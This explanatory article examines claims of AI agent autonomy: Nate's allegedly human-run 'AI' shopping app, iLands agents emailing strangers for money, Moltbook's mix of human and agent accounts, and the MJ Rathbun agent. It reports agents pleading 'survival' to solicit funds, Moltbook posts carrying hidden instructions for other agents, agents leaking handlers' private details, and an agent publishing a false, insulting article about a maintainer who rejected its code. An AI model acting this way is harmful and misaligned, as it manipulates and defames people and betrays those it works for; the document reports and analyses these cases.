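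According to prosecutors, Saniger told investors that Nate could "transact online without human intervention". When investors looked into the company more closely, he repeatedly said that the app was fully automated except for "edge cases", meaning orders the AI failed to complete. Prosecutors don't quote him giving an automation rate in their announcement, but his claim implies one close to 100%. They allege that the real rate was "effectively zero percent" and that Saniger knew it.

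The exception for edge cases would have made the claim hard to check. If the AI handles 980 of every 1,000 orders, people have to finish the other 20, so an investor who came across a few human workers would have seen nothing inconsistent with what Saniger had said. The investor would have needed to know what share of orders people were handling. Nate had a dashboard that displayed its automation rate, but prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret and justified this by calling the data a "trade secret". They say most of Nate's staff didn't know the rate.

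Prosecutors say that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre, known as "purchasing assistants", completed the app's orders by hand. According to a passage of the indictment quoted by PhilSTAR Life, a Philippine news site, a natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 left a backlog of purchases. Saniger allegedly had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania as a backup.

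At about the same time, with the holiday season coming, Saniger allegedly told his engineers to build bots, simple programs that follow fixed steps. He had earlier said that Nate did not use "dumb bots". Some orders therefore probably went through without a person typing in the details, which a defender of Nate could call automation. But Saniger had told investors that Nate had proprietary AI that could handle any shop, and such bots usually fail when a shop redesigns its checkout page.

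Saniger had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, and the indictment does not accuse Nate of having no AI. Prosecutors say instead that the technology never became able to complete purchases consistently. Saniger may have expected that it would eventually do what he claimed, but investors who put in more than $40 million would still have wanted to know that it couldn't yet.

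Nate differs from the accounts on X because the alleged human role went well beyond steering. Prosecutors allege that people did nearly all the work that customers credited to a machine, much as a hidden player moved the Mechanical Turk's pieces. Customers could not tell from the sneakers they received whether a model or a worker in the Philippines had entered the address.

### The iLands emails

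In September 2026 journalists and academics began reporting a stream of emails from AI agents asking for small sums of money. Most came from iLands, a platform that the start-up PawLogic launched in late July. PawLogic's founder, Kaixin Tang, previously worked at the technology companies ByteDance and SenseTime. PawLogic's press release *iLands launches* (2026) describes a society of agents that make "every decision independently".

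Ernie Smith, a freelance writer, received more than a dozen of the emails in three days. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), he writes that an agent called Leo Ashford pointed out that a poem on his website repeats a myth about the origin of the "404" error code, then offered its services as a researcher. Fees were usually around $25. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness, said he had received about 40 of the emails within a week, according to *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026). Most asked for a donation or offered paid work. Other agents offered to describe street-view images or to explain, for a fee, what an AI agent is.

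Some of the emails were plainly written to arouse pity, whether by a person or an agent. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, quotes an agent called Yun, which wrote that it had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20. It called looking for work "a survival mechanic for me" because every action used up its budget. Yun's profile picture appeared to show a child.

**What "shutdown" means.** Agents on iLands spend credits whenever they think, write or use a tool. PawLogic calls these credits tokens, but they are different from the tokens that traders buy. According to a post by Tang that Smith (2026) reproduced on Mastodon, a thousand credits cost about a dollar, a new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000, and the average agent spends about 230 a day. At that rate the starting balance lasts 13 to 43 days, and $20 would pay for about 87 more.

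An agent with no credits enters what Tang describes as a recoverable state, "Deep Rest". It stops running but keeps its records and possessions, and it can restart when somebody adds credits. Tang counted 173 of more than 27,000 agents in this state, or fewer than 1%. Phrases like "survival" and "keeping the lights on" make running out of credits sound more final than it is. PawLogic may have encouraged this impression. Tang calls the credits "metabolism", and in the press release, agents light virtual candles for a "fallen" one.

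On iLands, the user and PawLogic share the handler's role. Users can create an agent without programming and give it a name, a purpose and a personality, according to Inc. Russia's report on a *Nature* article. PawLogic supplies the harness around a model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. It also decides how many credits an agent gets and what happens when they run out. Smith's emails came from iLands.app addresses, so PawLogic presumably controls the mail system too and could stop the emails.

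Tang apologised to Sebo and told him that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. PawLogic's co-founder Lijin Chen told *Nature* that the company had not expected agents to seek out researchers as partners. Both statements may well be true. An agent with a shrinking balance, an email account and instructions about earning its living can email strangers without being told to. But PawLogic created that situation. Tang argues that his company "didn't invent token scarcity" because computing costs money. It does, but PawLogic could have billed users directly each month, as most software companies do, and the agents would then have had no balance to maintain.

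Forty emails to one philosopher look like a mailing campaign, but they could also come from separate agents that run on a few similar models, search for people interested in AI minds and find the same names. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier suggests a similar explanation for two emails he received from AI agents, which he doesn't link to iLands. He supposes that the models' training texts present him as somebody to write to about security. Tang has said that PawLogic is reviewing "cross-agent deduplication", which would prevent many agents from contacting the same person. This is consistent with agents choosing their targets separately, but doesn't prove that they do.

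One email to Schneier was unusually explicit about the agent's human-made goal. The agent wrote that it had received a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet containing $4.75 and 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. It also listed rules, including a ban on using its operator's identity. If the email is accurate, a person set the target, deadline and limits, and the agent chose to seek help by writing to Schneier.

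**Who receives the money.** PawLogic's press release states that payment for a job stays "with the agent". An agent can't open a bank account, so this must mean a balance that PawLogic records. Tedium reports that the agents work to pay for their own credits and don't make money for their creators, but Koebler thinks the creators could in theory profit. When an agent spends its earnings on credits, the money presumably goes to PawLogic, which has to pay for the computing. Tang says the company is covering much of that cost itself.

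According to Tang, users buy about 80% of their own agents' credits, so strangers seem to provide little of the income. PawLogic thus depends mainly on people who pay to keep their agents going, and an agent that writes movingly about running out of credits probably helps the business, whether or not anyone planned it.

A few agents did earn something. On 9 September, an agent named Pip wrote to Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge and Google DeepMind, asking for small paid jobs. newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*, a Greek article on the emails, reports that Pip said the decision to write was its own and claimed to have credits for another two and a half months. Pip was 12 days old and in no immediate danger of running out. An agent of that age that started with the largest balance and spent at the average rate would have had about one month left, so Pip had either spent less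 than average or received extra credits.

Shevlin posted the email on X. According to iLands, one reader then gave Pip a $20 job, and another paid $50 for a description of what it is like to be an AI agent. At the rate Tang gave, the $70 would keep an average agent running for about ten months.

### What sellers gain from the claim

Automation affects how profitably a company like Nate can grow. If a worker needs six minutes to complete an order, ten thousand orders a day would take 1,000 hours of work, or 125 people on eight-hour shifts. Ten times as many orders would take 1,250 people, while software could handle the increase at a much lower cost. Investors would reasonably pay far more for a company that had automated its orders. DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on “AI washing”* (2025) explains that lawyers call exaggerated claims of such automation "AI washing".

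aixbt's handlers were selling something slightly different. Traders can get market opinions from thousands of people, most of whom own the coins they recommend. A machine that reads the whole market without a stake in it sounds more trustworthy, although aixbt has a token of its own and handlers who can change its prompt.

Autonomy is a large part of iLands' appeal. The person who gave Pip $50 wanted an agent's own account of its existence, and would probably not have paid that much for a text drafted by Pip's user. PawLogic plans to use records of the agents' behaviour to train models and eventually to predict how groups of agents will react to new rules. Those records would be worth much less if people had secretly directed the agents.

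The claim can also help a company avoid blame. Smith believes that the emails violate American law on commercial email. If each agent decided on its own to send them, PawLogic can present the flood as a surprising result of its experiment rather than its own marketing. Tang didn't go that far. He acknowledged that the burden on recipients was "just as real", and PawLogic added an unsubscribe link. But Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) reports Chen's warning that the company can't guarantee it will stop malicious behaviour, especially when users try to provoke it. iLands claimed more than 81,000 active agents by 25 September.

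### How outsiders found out

The aixbt break-in came to light the day it happened because the theft was visible on a public ledger and the handlers had to explain where the money had gone. They disclosed the dashboard only because the intruder had used it. Followers learned that the handlers could steer the agent but got no record of when they had done so.

The Information reported in 2022 that Nate used human labour in place of AI, about three years before the charges (Fortune, 2025). Customers could not have discovered this from their orders, and Saniger allegedly gave false answers to investors who asked him directly. The indictment also describes what he allegedly told his staff and who could see the automation rate. Such details normally stay inside a company unless an employee talks or investigators obtain its records.

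The journalists who covered iLands had received the emails themselves, so they could count and compare them. They could also read Tang's public posts about the credit system. The subject line or first few sentences usually identified the sender as an AI agent. It is harder to find out whether people were involved in particular emails. Tang did not answer Smith's questions, and his statement that nobody directed the agents is based on PawLogic's own review. According to the press release, however, every agent leaves a detailed history of what it knew, which choices it faced and what it did next. If PawLogic published Pip's history for 9 September, with the instructions from Pip's user, readers could see how the email to Shevlin came about.

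## Moltbook: a social network said to be run by AI agents

Moltbook is an online forum, laid out like Reddit, where AI agents are supposed to post and people can only read. It opened on 28 January 2026. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, reports that its founder, Matt Schlicht, apparently had his own AI agent build the site. Earlier disputes about autonomy had mostly concerned one account at a time, but within a week of Moltbook's opening, the question applied to more than a million accounts.

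### How an agent joined

Most agents on Moltbook used OpenClaw, a free harness that Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. An OpenClaw agent runs on its handler's computer or a rented server, and handlers can let it use the files and programs there. To connect an agent to Moltbook, the handler chose a name, linked an X account and posted a tweet claiming the agent (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*). OpenClaw's scheduler then woke the agent at set intervals and prompted it to work through a checklist of reading the feed, posting, commenting and voting. Moltbook's instruction file for agents set a minimum of four hours between visits and suggested topics such as "share something you helped your human with today".

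The tweet proved that somebody with an X account had claimed the agent, but not that a language model was writing the agent's posts.

By 2 February Moltbook was reporting more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early study of the network. Agents seemed to be debating whether they were conscious. They had a religion called Crustafarianism, with crustaceans and moulting as its symbols. They also posted manifestos against humanity and talked about private channels and a secret language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which machine intelligence grows beyond human control. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

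Some researchers accepted the site's description of itself. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that "there are no human users in the interaction loop". By contrast, *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that one person may control several accounts and that some posts may come from people imitating agents.

### 17,000 human accounts

A setup error left Moltbook's database open to anyone on the internet. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by Wiz, a security company that found the error, gives a figure of about 17,000 human accounts behind the advertised 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents each on average. Moltbook didn't limit how many agents one person could register, and one researcher registered some 500,000 accounts, equal to a third of the advertised total. If the 1.5 million included those accounts, everyone else had about 59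 agents on average.

Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". That fairly describes the registrations, but of the roughly 1.6 million agents Luo and colleagues found on 2 February, only 20,894 (1.3%) had ever posted. That is not many more than the number of human accounts, so the typical handler probably had one or two agents that posted, and some handlers also had many dormant ones.

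Some people did run fleets of agents. In a February study of Moltbook's posting times, Li found that 31% of the agents active in the first days shared a base name with at least two others, such as 167 versions of "coalition_node". This slightly overstates the share of agents in fleets, because many people could independently call an agent "Gpt". There may also be fewer people than human accounts. Nearly a third of the X accounts that Li found behind the agents had no followers, which suggests that some people opened several.

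Wiz also found that a person could post through the interface meant for agents, with no model involved, and Moltbook would display the post as an agent's. A handler needed only the agent's API key to do this. The open database contained every agent's key, so anyone who found it could post as somebody else's agent. Wiz changed the text of an existing post to show that outsiders could edit posts too.

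Moltbook closed the last gap at about 01:00 UTC on 1 February, three hours after Wiz first contacted it. Wiz does not report that anyone had abused the keys, but nobody can be certain that a post from the site's first four days came from the agent named on it. Handlers still had the keys to their own agents after the repair. *When Agents Talk* describes people getting past Moltbook's agent check to flood the site with spam and posts containing hidden instructions for other agents.

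### Humans behind the viral posts

One of the posts Karpathy shared called for private spaces where humans could not see agents' conversations. It included the line "Every time we coordinate, we perform for a public audience." According to Business Today (2026), *MIT Technology Review* later found that a human pretending to be a bot had written the post. The magazine called the site "AI theater". Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI, found that several other famous screenshots could be traced to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

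These checks covered a handful of widely shared posts, which were the most likely to be fake. People with a product to sell have a good reason to write shocking posts, and readers share shocking posts. The hundreds of thousands of posts that nobody shared could easily have different origins.

*MIT Technology Review* went further, describing even the posts that bots had written as "more puppetry than autonomy" (quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook*, 2026). Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which develops agents for businesses, told the magazine that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". People did have to create the accounts and write the prompts, but "explicit" goes too far for an agent that replies at three in the morning to a post its handler has never seen.

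### Sorting accounts by their timing

Li, of Tsinghua University, wanted a test that would work for the whole site. He collected all 226,938 public posts up to 10 February and 447,043 comments, about 12% of all comments. The posts and comments came from 55,932 accounts.

An agent that a scheduler wakes every few hours should post at fairly even intervals, whereas people prompt their agents whenever they are at the computer. Li tested for this difference using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap.

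Suppose an account leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between its posts. The average gap is 4 hours. The gaps differ from the average by 0, 0, 1 and −1 hours, and the squares of these differences average 0.5. The square root of that, 0.71 hours, is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Dividing it by the average gap gives a coefficient of variation of 0.18. A second account leaves gaps of 0.2, 9, 0.5 and 6.3 hours. Its average gap is also 4 hours, but its standard deviation is about 3.8 hours and its coefficient is 0.94.

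Li calculated the coefficient for every account with at least five posts. He ignored comments, because agents can answer a mention at any time, and dropped gaps of less than a second as duplicates.

| Li's class | Coefficient | Accounts | Share | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very regular | Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| Regular | 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
| Mixed | 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
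| Irregular | 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Very irregular | Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

Li therefore classified 15.3% of these accounts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The other 82% of accounts on the site posted too rarely to classify. "Human-influenced" could mean that a person typed the posts or only that a person told the agent when to post.

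The second account in the example looks much like a person posting between other activities, but its value of 0.94 puts it in the mixed class. With so few gaps, the class can depend on which formula is used. Statisticians often divide the sum of the squared differences by one less than the number of gaps, which would raise 0.94 to 1.09 and make the account "irregular". Li does not say which version he used. The choice makes almost no difference for accounts with hundreds of posts.

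### Where the viral stories began

Li then searched for the first post on each of six subjects that had made headlines and looked up the timing class of the account that wrote it. Li also compared how common each subject was before and after the site went offline in early February.

| Subject | First post (UTC) | First account's timing | Share of content before and after | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
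| Consciousness | 28 January, 19:25 | Irregular | 10.2%, then 4.0% | Human |
| Cryptocurrency | 29 January, 00:42 | Irregular | Fell 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | 29 January, 20:40 | Irregular | 0.51%, then 0.18% | Human |
| Hostility to humans | 30 January, 01:01 | Mixed (0.88) | 0.43%, then 0.06% | Human |
| "My human" | Not given | Unclassified | 17.2%, then 4.4% | Suggested by Moltbook |
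| Secret language | Not given | Unclassified | 0.75%, then 0.48% | Unclear |

None of the six subjects began with an account that Li classified as autonomous. He concluded that the stories behind the headlines were "overwhelmingly human-driven". This goes further than the evidence, because an account's coefficient describes all its posts together and can't show whether a person was involved in its first post on a subject.

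The post that inspired the others is also hard to identify. Li searched for keywords such as "awareness" and "existence", but the first post containing one of them may not have inspired the later ones, because agents running on similar models can take up the same subject separately. Li thought that the founding post of Crustafarianism, which advertised 63 "Prophet seats", had the hallmarks of human creative writing. But Ayrey's two copies of Claude had invented a joke religion in 2024 in a conversation with no human taking part.

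Li classified a subject as human if the first account to raise it posted irregularly or if its share of the site's content fell by more than half. Hostility to humans met only the second criterion. But mentions of "my human" fell by almost three quarters, and Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's own instruction file, so a subject can evidently decline steeply even if humans didn't write the posts. Casual chat of all kinds fell by about 60% over the same period, while technical posts increased. Part of what Li measured may have been a change in which agents were still posting.

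### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li had no list of accounts with known human authors, so he used the shutdown to check his classification of accounts by posting times. Moltbook reset every agent's login when it came back, so handlers had to reconnect their agents. Li found that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. He took this as confirmation that people were actively attending to the irregular accounts.

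The result is hard to interpret. If every agent needed a person to reconnect it, the first to return were those with attentive handlers, who may still let their agents write freely. Elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that in the days after the restart, agents on a schedule needed no reconfiguration and resumed before the human-run ones. That would explain why the share of regular accounts rose from 9.2% just before the shutdown to 47.9% just after it. The six-hour and three-day figures could both be correct, but the two explanations contradict each other.

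The dates of the shutdown are also inconsistent. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but his Methods section dates it from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is about 68 hours. A start on 1 February, the date in his introduction, would give 44 hours and fit better with Wiz's timeline, since Wiz was still editing a live post after midnight that day. Activity did not stop completely during the shutdown. Li counts 101 comments by four accounts on 2 February, and the posts Luo and colleagues collected also run to that day.

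The shutdown may have distorted Li's classes. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and twelve times after it, has twenty gaps of 4 hours and one of 48. That gives a coefficient of 1.5, so Li's method would classify the agent as human-influenced. His description of the method mentions removing very short gaps but not this long one. If he left it in, it raised the coefficient of every account that posted on both sides of the shutdown, including many of those that came back in the first six hours. That would also help explain why regular accounts make up 15.3% of the total over the whole fortnight but 39% to 48% in the short periods after the restart.

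### A human with a timer and an agent on a laptop

Even with perfect data, the coefficient measures how evenly an account spaces its posts, which is only loosely related to who decides what it posts. The table applies it to some invented accounts.

| How the account works | Coefficient | Li's class |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes posts in advance, and a program publishes one every four hours | 0 | Very regular |
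| An agent wakes every four hours and posts each time, under a prompt to advertise a coin | 0 | Very regular |
| An agent wakes every four hours and decides to post half the time | 0.71 | Mixed |
| An agent posts every half hour from nine to five, then its handler closes the laptop | 2.6 | Very irregular |

The third row follows from a general rule. If an agent wakes on a fixed schedule and posts with probability *p* each time, its coefficient is √(1 − *p*). The agent has to post more than three-quarters of the time to get below 0.5, so the method tends to penalise agents that decide whether they have something worth posting, as agents on Moltbook were supposed to do.

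Li admits that a handler could imitate an agent by sending prompts on a schedule, but argues that this would be inconvenient and that the content of the posts could still reveal the handler. Scheduling a post is not very inconvenient, since it takes one line in a common system tool. Content also did not help in his own data, where, as noted earlier, suspicious themes had no significant association with timing.

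Some of the accounts he classified as autonomous also look somewhat unlike ordinary OpenClaw agents. They posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or about every two hours. An agent that respected the four-hour minimum could visit only six times a day, and if it posted twice per visit, the gaps between its posts would have been uneven. Someone had probably set many of these accounts to a faster timer.

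Li also replies that his conclusions held when he moved the thresholds up or down by 0.1. But other reasonable choices of method change the share of suspected humans by much more. Luo and colleagues also used timing to find accounts that people might be running by hand. One of their filters flagged 8.8% of their sample and a stricter one 20.1%. These figures are not strictly comparable with Li's 54.8% because their sample included accounts with a single post.

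Li calls for experiments in which the researchers know which agents had human prompting. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes how researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook. Their setup shows why timing can be a misleading sign of human influence. A timer woke each agent every 20 minutes for a week, and the agent then followed a seven-step script the researchers had written, so the timing was regular even though the human steering was heavy. When a session failed, the researchers restarted it by hand, sometimes at a different frequency, which made the timing less regular but added no human-written text to the posts.

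Li wrote the paper in under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools to do it, and warns that errors may remain.

### Speeds that no typist could reach

Very fast posting is better evidence of automation than regular posting. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of its data. It also used the coefficient of variation, but included comments, and found that 99 of the 100 were irregular. Yet most of these accounts acted every few minutes or faster, and the busiest took 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, so irregular timing is not a reliable sign of a human. An account in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or one every three and a half minutes day and night, although Moltbook nominally allowed one every 30 minutes.

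Lewis used posting speed to identify real agents among 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from Moltbook's first twelve days. One of these agents, Dominus, posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous comment. Lewis claims in the paper's abstract that such signatures "rule out human puppeteering". They rule out a person typing into the site in real time. A person could still have written both comments beforehand and had a script send them, though there is no obvious reason to do so, and a person could certainly have written the agent's prompt.

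Li's data include an example of machine-speed posting under human direction. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. That was about a third of all the comments he had collected by then. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Li concluded that one person was running all four with a script. He also found that their comments were more varied than those of other accounts, which he thought might point to several people or to deliberately varied prompts.

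*Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues that no method can determine whether an agent or a human directed an individual post, though patterns across many posts are informative. Li does not think the problem is hopeless, but his method also gives results only for accounts and groups of accounts.

### Evidence of real agents

Most of these studies conclude that language models wrote many of the posts. Luo and colleagues have some of the best evidence on what shaped those posts. They matched 10,659 agents with their handlers' X accounts and compared the two on 43 features, including topics, moral vocabulary, mood and sentence length. Agents resembled their own handlers more than they resembled randomly chosen users. Handlers writing the posts themselves would also explain this, but the resemblance remained after the researchers removed the accounts that their timing filters had flagged.

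Agents with no public description still resembled their handlers. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that agents pick up their handlers' habits from everyday use, through conversations and files on the computer. This is plausible, but handlers describe an agent's personality in private files, so an agent with an empty public profile may still have had detailed instructions. Either way, handlers can evidently have a strong influence on their agents without writing or editing any posts.

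Luo and colleagues used a model to search agents' posts for personal details about their handlers, and it found some for 34.6% of agents, including jobs, health problems and finances. Human checks showed that 12% of the model's confident findings were wrong, as were 41% of its less confident ones. Even so, a person posing as an agent would have little reason to publish details of their own finances, so these posts look like the work of agents that had access to private information and poor judgement about sharing it.

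Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* suggests asking whether a post has a real cause. For example, if an agent complains that its human makes it work on an annoying cryptocurrency site, the question is whether that site exists. By this test, a post can be more than role-play whether or not the agent is conscious.

Lewis applies a similar test to the agents' descriptions of themselves. On the site's first evening, Dominus wrote that its memory reset with every session and that it kept its memories in a file, which is how OpenClaw works. Lewis argues that because companies had finished training the models before Moltbook opened, agents that described the site accurately must have got the information from the harness or the site itself. Other agents borrowed the chains of named transmitters that Islamic scholars use to authenticate sayings of the Prophet, as a model for checking whether add-on software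 was safe.

Handlers' instructions also lost some of their effect. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents drifted from the roles their handlers had given them towards the general habits they had learned in training, and began to write more of what other agents upvoted.

The agents had few back-and-forth exchanges, however. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's posts, the second commented on the first's about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in human networks. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), Lingyao Li, Ma and colleagues also found little reciprocity in a separate set of 122,438 posts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether this is a shallow copy of human social media or a different form of social behaviour.

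### After the first weeks

Li wrote that Moltbook "had largely wound down by February 6", and three-quarters of the accounts he had first classified as autonomous made no posts in his later data. But more than 37,000 accounts posted for the first time after his initial observation period, and by 12 February the site displayed 2.6 million registered agents.

Moltbook was still online when Lewis checked it in July 2026. The early posts Lewis looked up were unchanged, and the instruction file still suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day.

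## MJ Rathbun: an agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, while researchers were still trying to tell Moltbook's agents from its humans, another OpenClaw agent, MJ Rathbun, published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. Nobody knew who had set the agent up. In earlier disputes, a handler or a company usually claimed that an agent acted by itself, and sceptics suspected that people were doing more of the work. This time the claim came from Shambaugh, who thought that probably no human had ordered the article. Sceptics suspected that somebody had ordered it and was using the agent to avoid blame.

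### The rejected code and the article

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. Anyone can propose a change to its code on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, and the maintainers decide whether to accept it. As Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts on his blog, the project had received so many poor proposals written with AI that it now required a human who could show they understood each change.

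The agent's account proposed its change on 10 February. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, dates the account to 31 January, three days after Moltbook opened. The change replaced one way of combining arrays of numbers with a faster one, which the agent's blog said cut the running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Willison (2026) judged the proposal to be clearly AI-generated and noticed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the account's profile, a typical sign of OpenClaw. The agent's name also fits the crustacean theme, since Mary Jane Rathbun was an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans. One of Shambaugh's readers traced the account's profile picture to her.

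Shambaugh closed the proposal, saying the task was for human contributors. He had spent longer describing the task than it would have taken him to make the change, because he wanted a beginner to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having.

The agent then published a roughly 1,100-word article titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It claimed that Shambaugh had rejected the code because he feared AI would make him worthless, and called him a hypocrite because he had made similar speed improvements himself. The agent used personal information from elsewhere on the internet and presented invented details as facts. It posted a link to the article under its rejected proposal. In a second post, it listed lessons from the affair, including "Fight back". The agent later apologised, but the article stayed online and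 the agent kept proposing code to other projects.

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its article without his reply.

### Clues from the account

Shambaugh thought that no human had ordered the article. His first reason was that people set up OpenClaw agents in order to leave them alone for days, but this general pattern is weak evidence about what this particular handler did. OpenClaw runs on the handler's own machine, so Shambaugh had no company to ask, and he asked the handler to contact him, anonymously if necessary.

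He wanted whoever replied to prove control of the agent's accounts by sending him a message containing a unique key and then posting the same key from one of those accounts. He also wanted the history of the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, which both the handler and the agent can edit.

While he waited, a reader named Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the times of the account's GitHub activity. Shambaugh found that the account had acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the article eight hours into this stretch. He took the pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern is good evidence that a program was doing the work, since a person couldn't have kept it up for that long, but someone could have ordered the attack on Shambaugh in seconds without changing the pattern. He acknowledged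 that the timing didn't settle whether the handler had directed the article. A chart of activity by time of day might have hinted at the handler's time zone, but the agent was mostly answering other people, so the chart probably showed when American users were awake.

Shambaugh noted that the agent produced posts of about a thousand words back to back, with research and obvious errors, faster than a person could have. The posts were also full of dashes, bold type, lists and short leading questions. This suggests that a model wrote the article, but it doesn't show whether a person told it to.

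In a GitHub comment, the agent wrote that its handler had told it to "work out issues with maintainers" and not to waste tokens arguing, but that this instruction came only after the matplotlib incident. The agent also claimed in the comment that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh called the comment confused and advised his readers not to give it much weight.

Press coverage was also unreliable. The technology news site Ars Technica withdrew its article about the case because it contained quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up.

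### What the handler said

Six days after the article, an anonymous person came forward as the handler in a post on the agent's blog. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* summarises the post, and Shambaugh quotes long passages. The handler called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not leak the handler's personal data. The handler switched between models from several companies so that no single company would see everything the agent was doing.

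The agent's main job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and propose the fixes. The handler also had it schedule its own reminders to check GitHub for replies, and told it to blog often about its work and its dealings with people on GitHub. According to the handler, supervision after that consisted of five-to-ten-word messages such as "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on its code, the handler usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

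The handler denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh and said they had not reviewed the article before it was published. Between these two denials, Shambaugh's copy of the statement has the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Taken literally, this is a confession, but the handler almost certainly left out a "not", since the statement has other slips. The handler says that when the agent reported the angry reactions, they replied only "you should act more professional".

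### Shambaugh's odds

Once he had read the statement, Shambaugh put a figure on each explanation.

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence he lists |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article without orders, review or approval | 75% | The 59 hours of activity; the AI-like writing; the handler's denial; the apology; no further attacks |
| The handler ordered the article, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | An anonymous and unverifiable handler; no logs beyond GitHub; six days of silence; hype around OpenClaw |
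| A person wrote it, or prompted it in an ordinary chat, and there was no agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind; human activity on Moltbook |

For the last row, he cites Li's study of posting times on Moltbook. He takes it to show that 54% of the activity came from humans posing as bots, though he admits that the figure may partly reflect people prompting real agents.

By these odds, an attack without orders was 3.75 times as likely as one that the handler ordered or approved. That ratio must come from how people normally use OpenClaw, from motive, and from what the agent and the handler wrote. The hours of activity and the writing style would look the same in either case, so they count only against the last explanation.

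Shambaugh argues that a troll would have attacked again instead of apologising, and that nobody had much reason to expect the article to go viral. On the other side, somebody created a cryptocurrency token called RATHBUN within two hours of the story becoming popular on the forum Hacker News. Shambaugh thinks the token more likely came from outsiders hoping for a quick profit. That seems right, since memecoins appeared around Truth Terminal in the same way.

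He also takes the article staying online after the apology as a sign that the handler was absent, but this point is weaker. The handler admits to hearing about the reaction from the agent and replying to it, so leaving the article up was a human decision, even if nobody had approved it beforehand.

### How much of the statement can be checked

The statement appeared on the agent's blog, so its author evidently had access to the agent's accounts. The statement also fits the public record. The agent worked through GitHub's command-line tool, as the handler described, and the blog had posts from before the quarrel, so nobody set it up for the attack. Shambaugh is fairly confident that a person wrote the statement, because it rambles and contains spelling mistakes. It also uses curly apostrophes, which word processors insert, while the agent's posts use straight ones.

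The private messages between the handler and the agent are the most important evidence of whether it acted on its own, but outsiders can't check them. The handler quoted a few, either from memory or selectively, and Shambaugh had no activity logs beyond the agent's actions on GitHub. Even a cooperative AI company could have supplied only part of the record, because the handler had spread the work over several companies.

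The only other source on these messages is the agent's comment on GitHub, which doesn't match the handler's account very well. The handler says the only response to the complaints was the line about acting more professionally, but the agent reported two different pieces of advice. These may date from a later occasion, or the model may have made them up. In both accounts, no advice came before the article, which Shambaugh counts as evidence that the agent acted on its own. But the handler's setup shaped what the agent wrote, so the two accounts are hardly independent.

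The handler had a clear motive to claim that the agent was autonomous, because letting an experiment get out of hand is merely careless, while ordering a false and insulting article about a named volunteer is harassment. Alex Z, one of Shambaugh's readers, argued that blackmail requires intent under current law, so a person who only told an agent to contribute code would almost certainly not be liable if it blackmailed somebody. That is a reader's opinion about a different offence, but it shows how useful the excuse could be. The handler was also anonymous and so risked little by lying, because nobody could hold them accountable for the statement.

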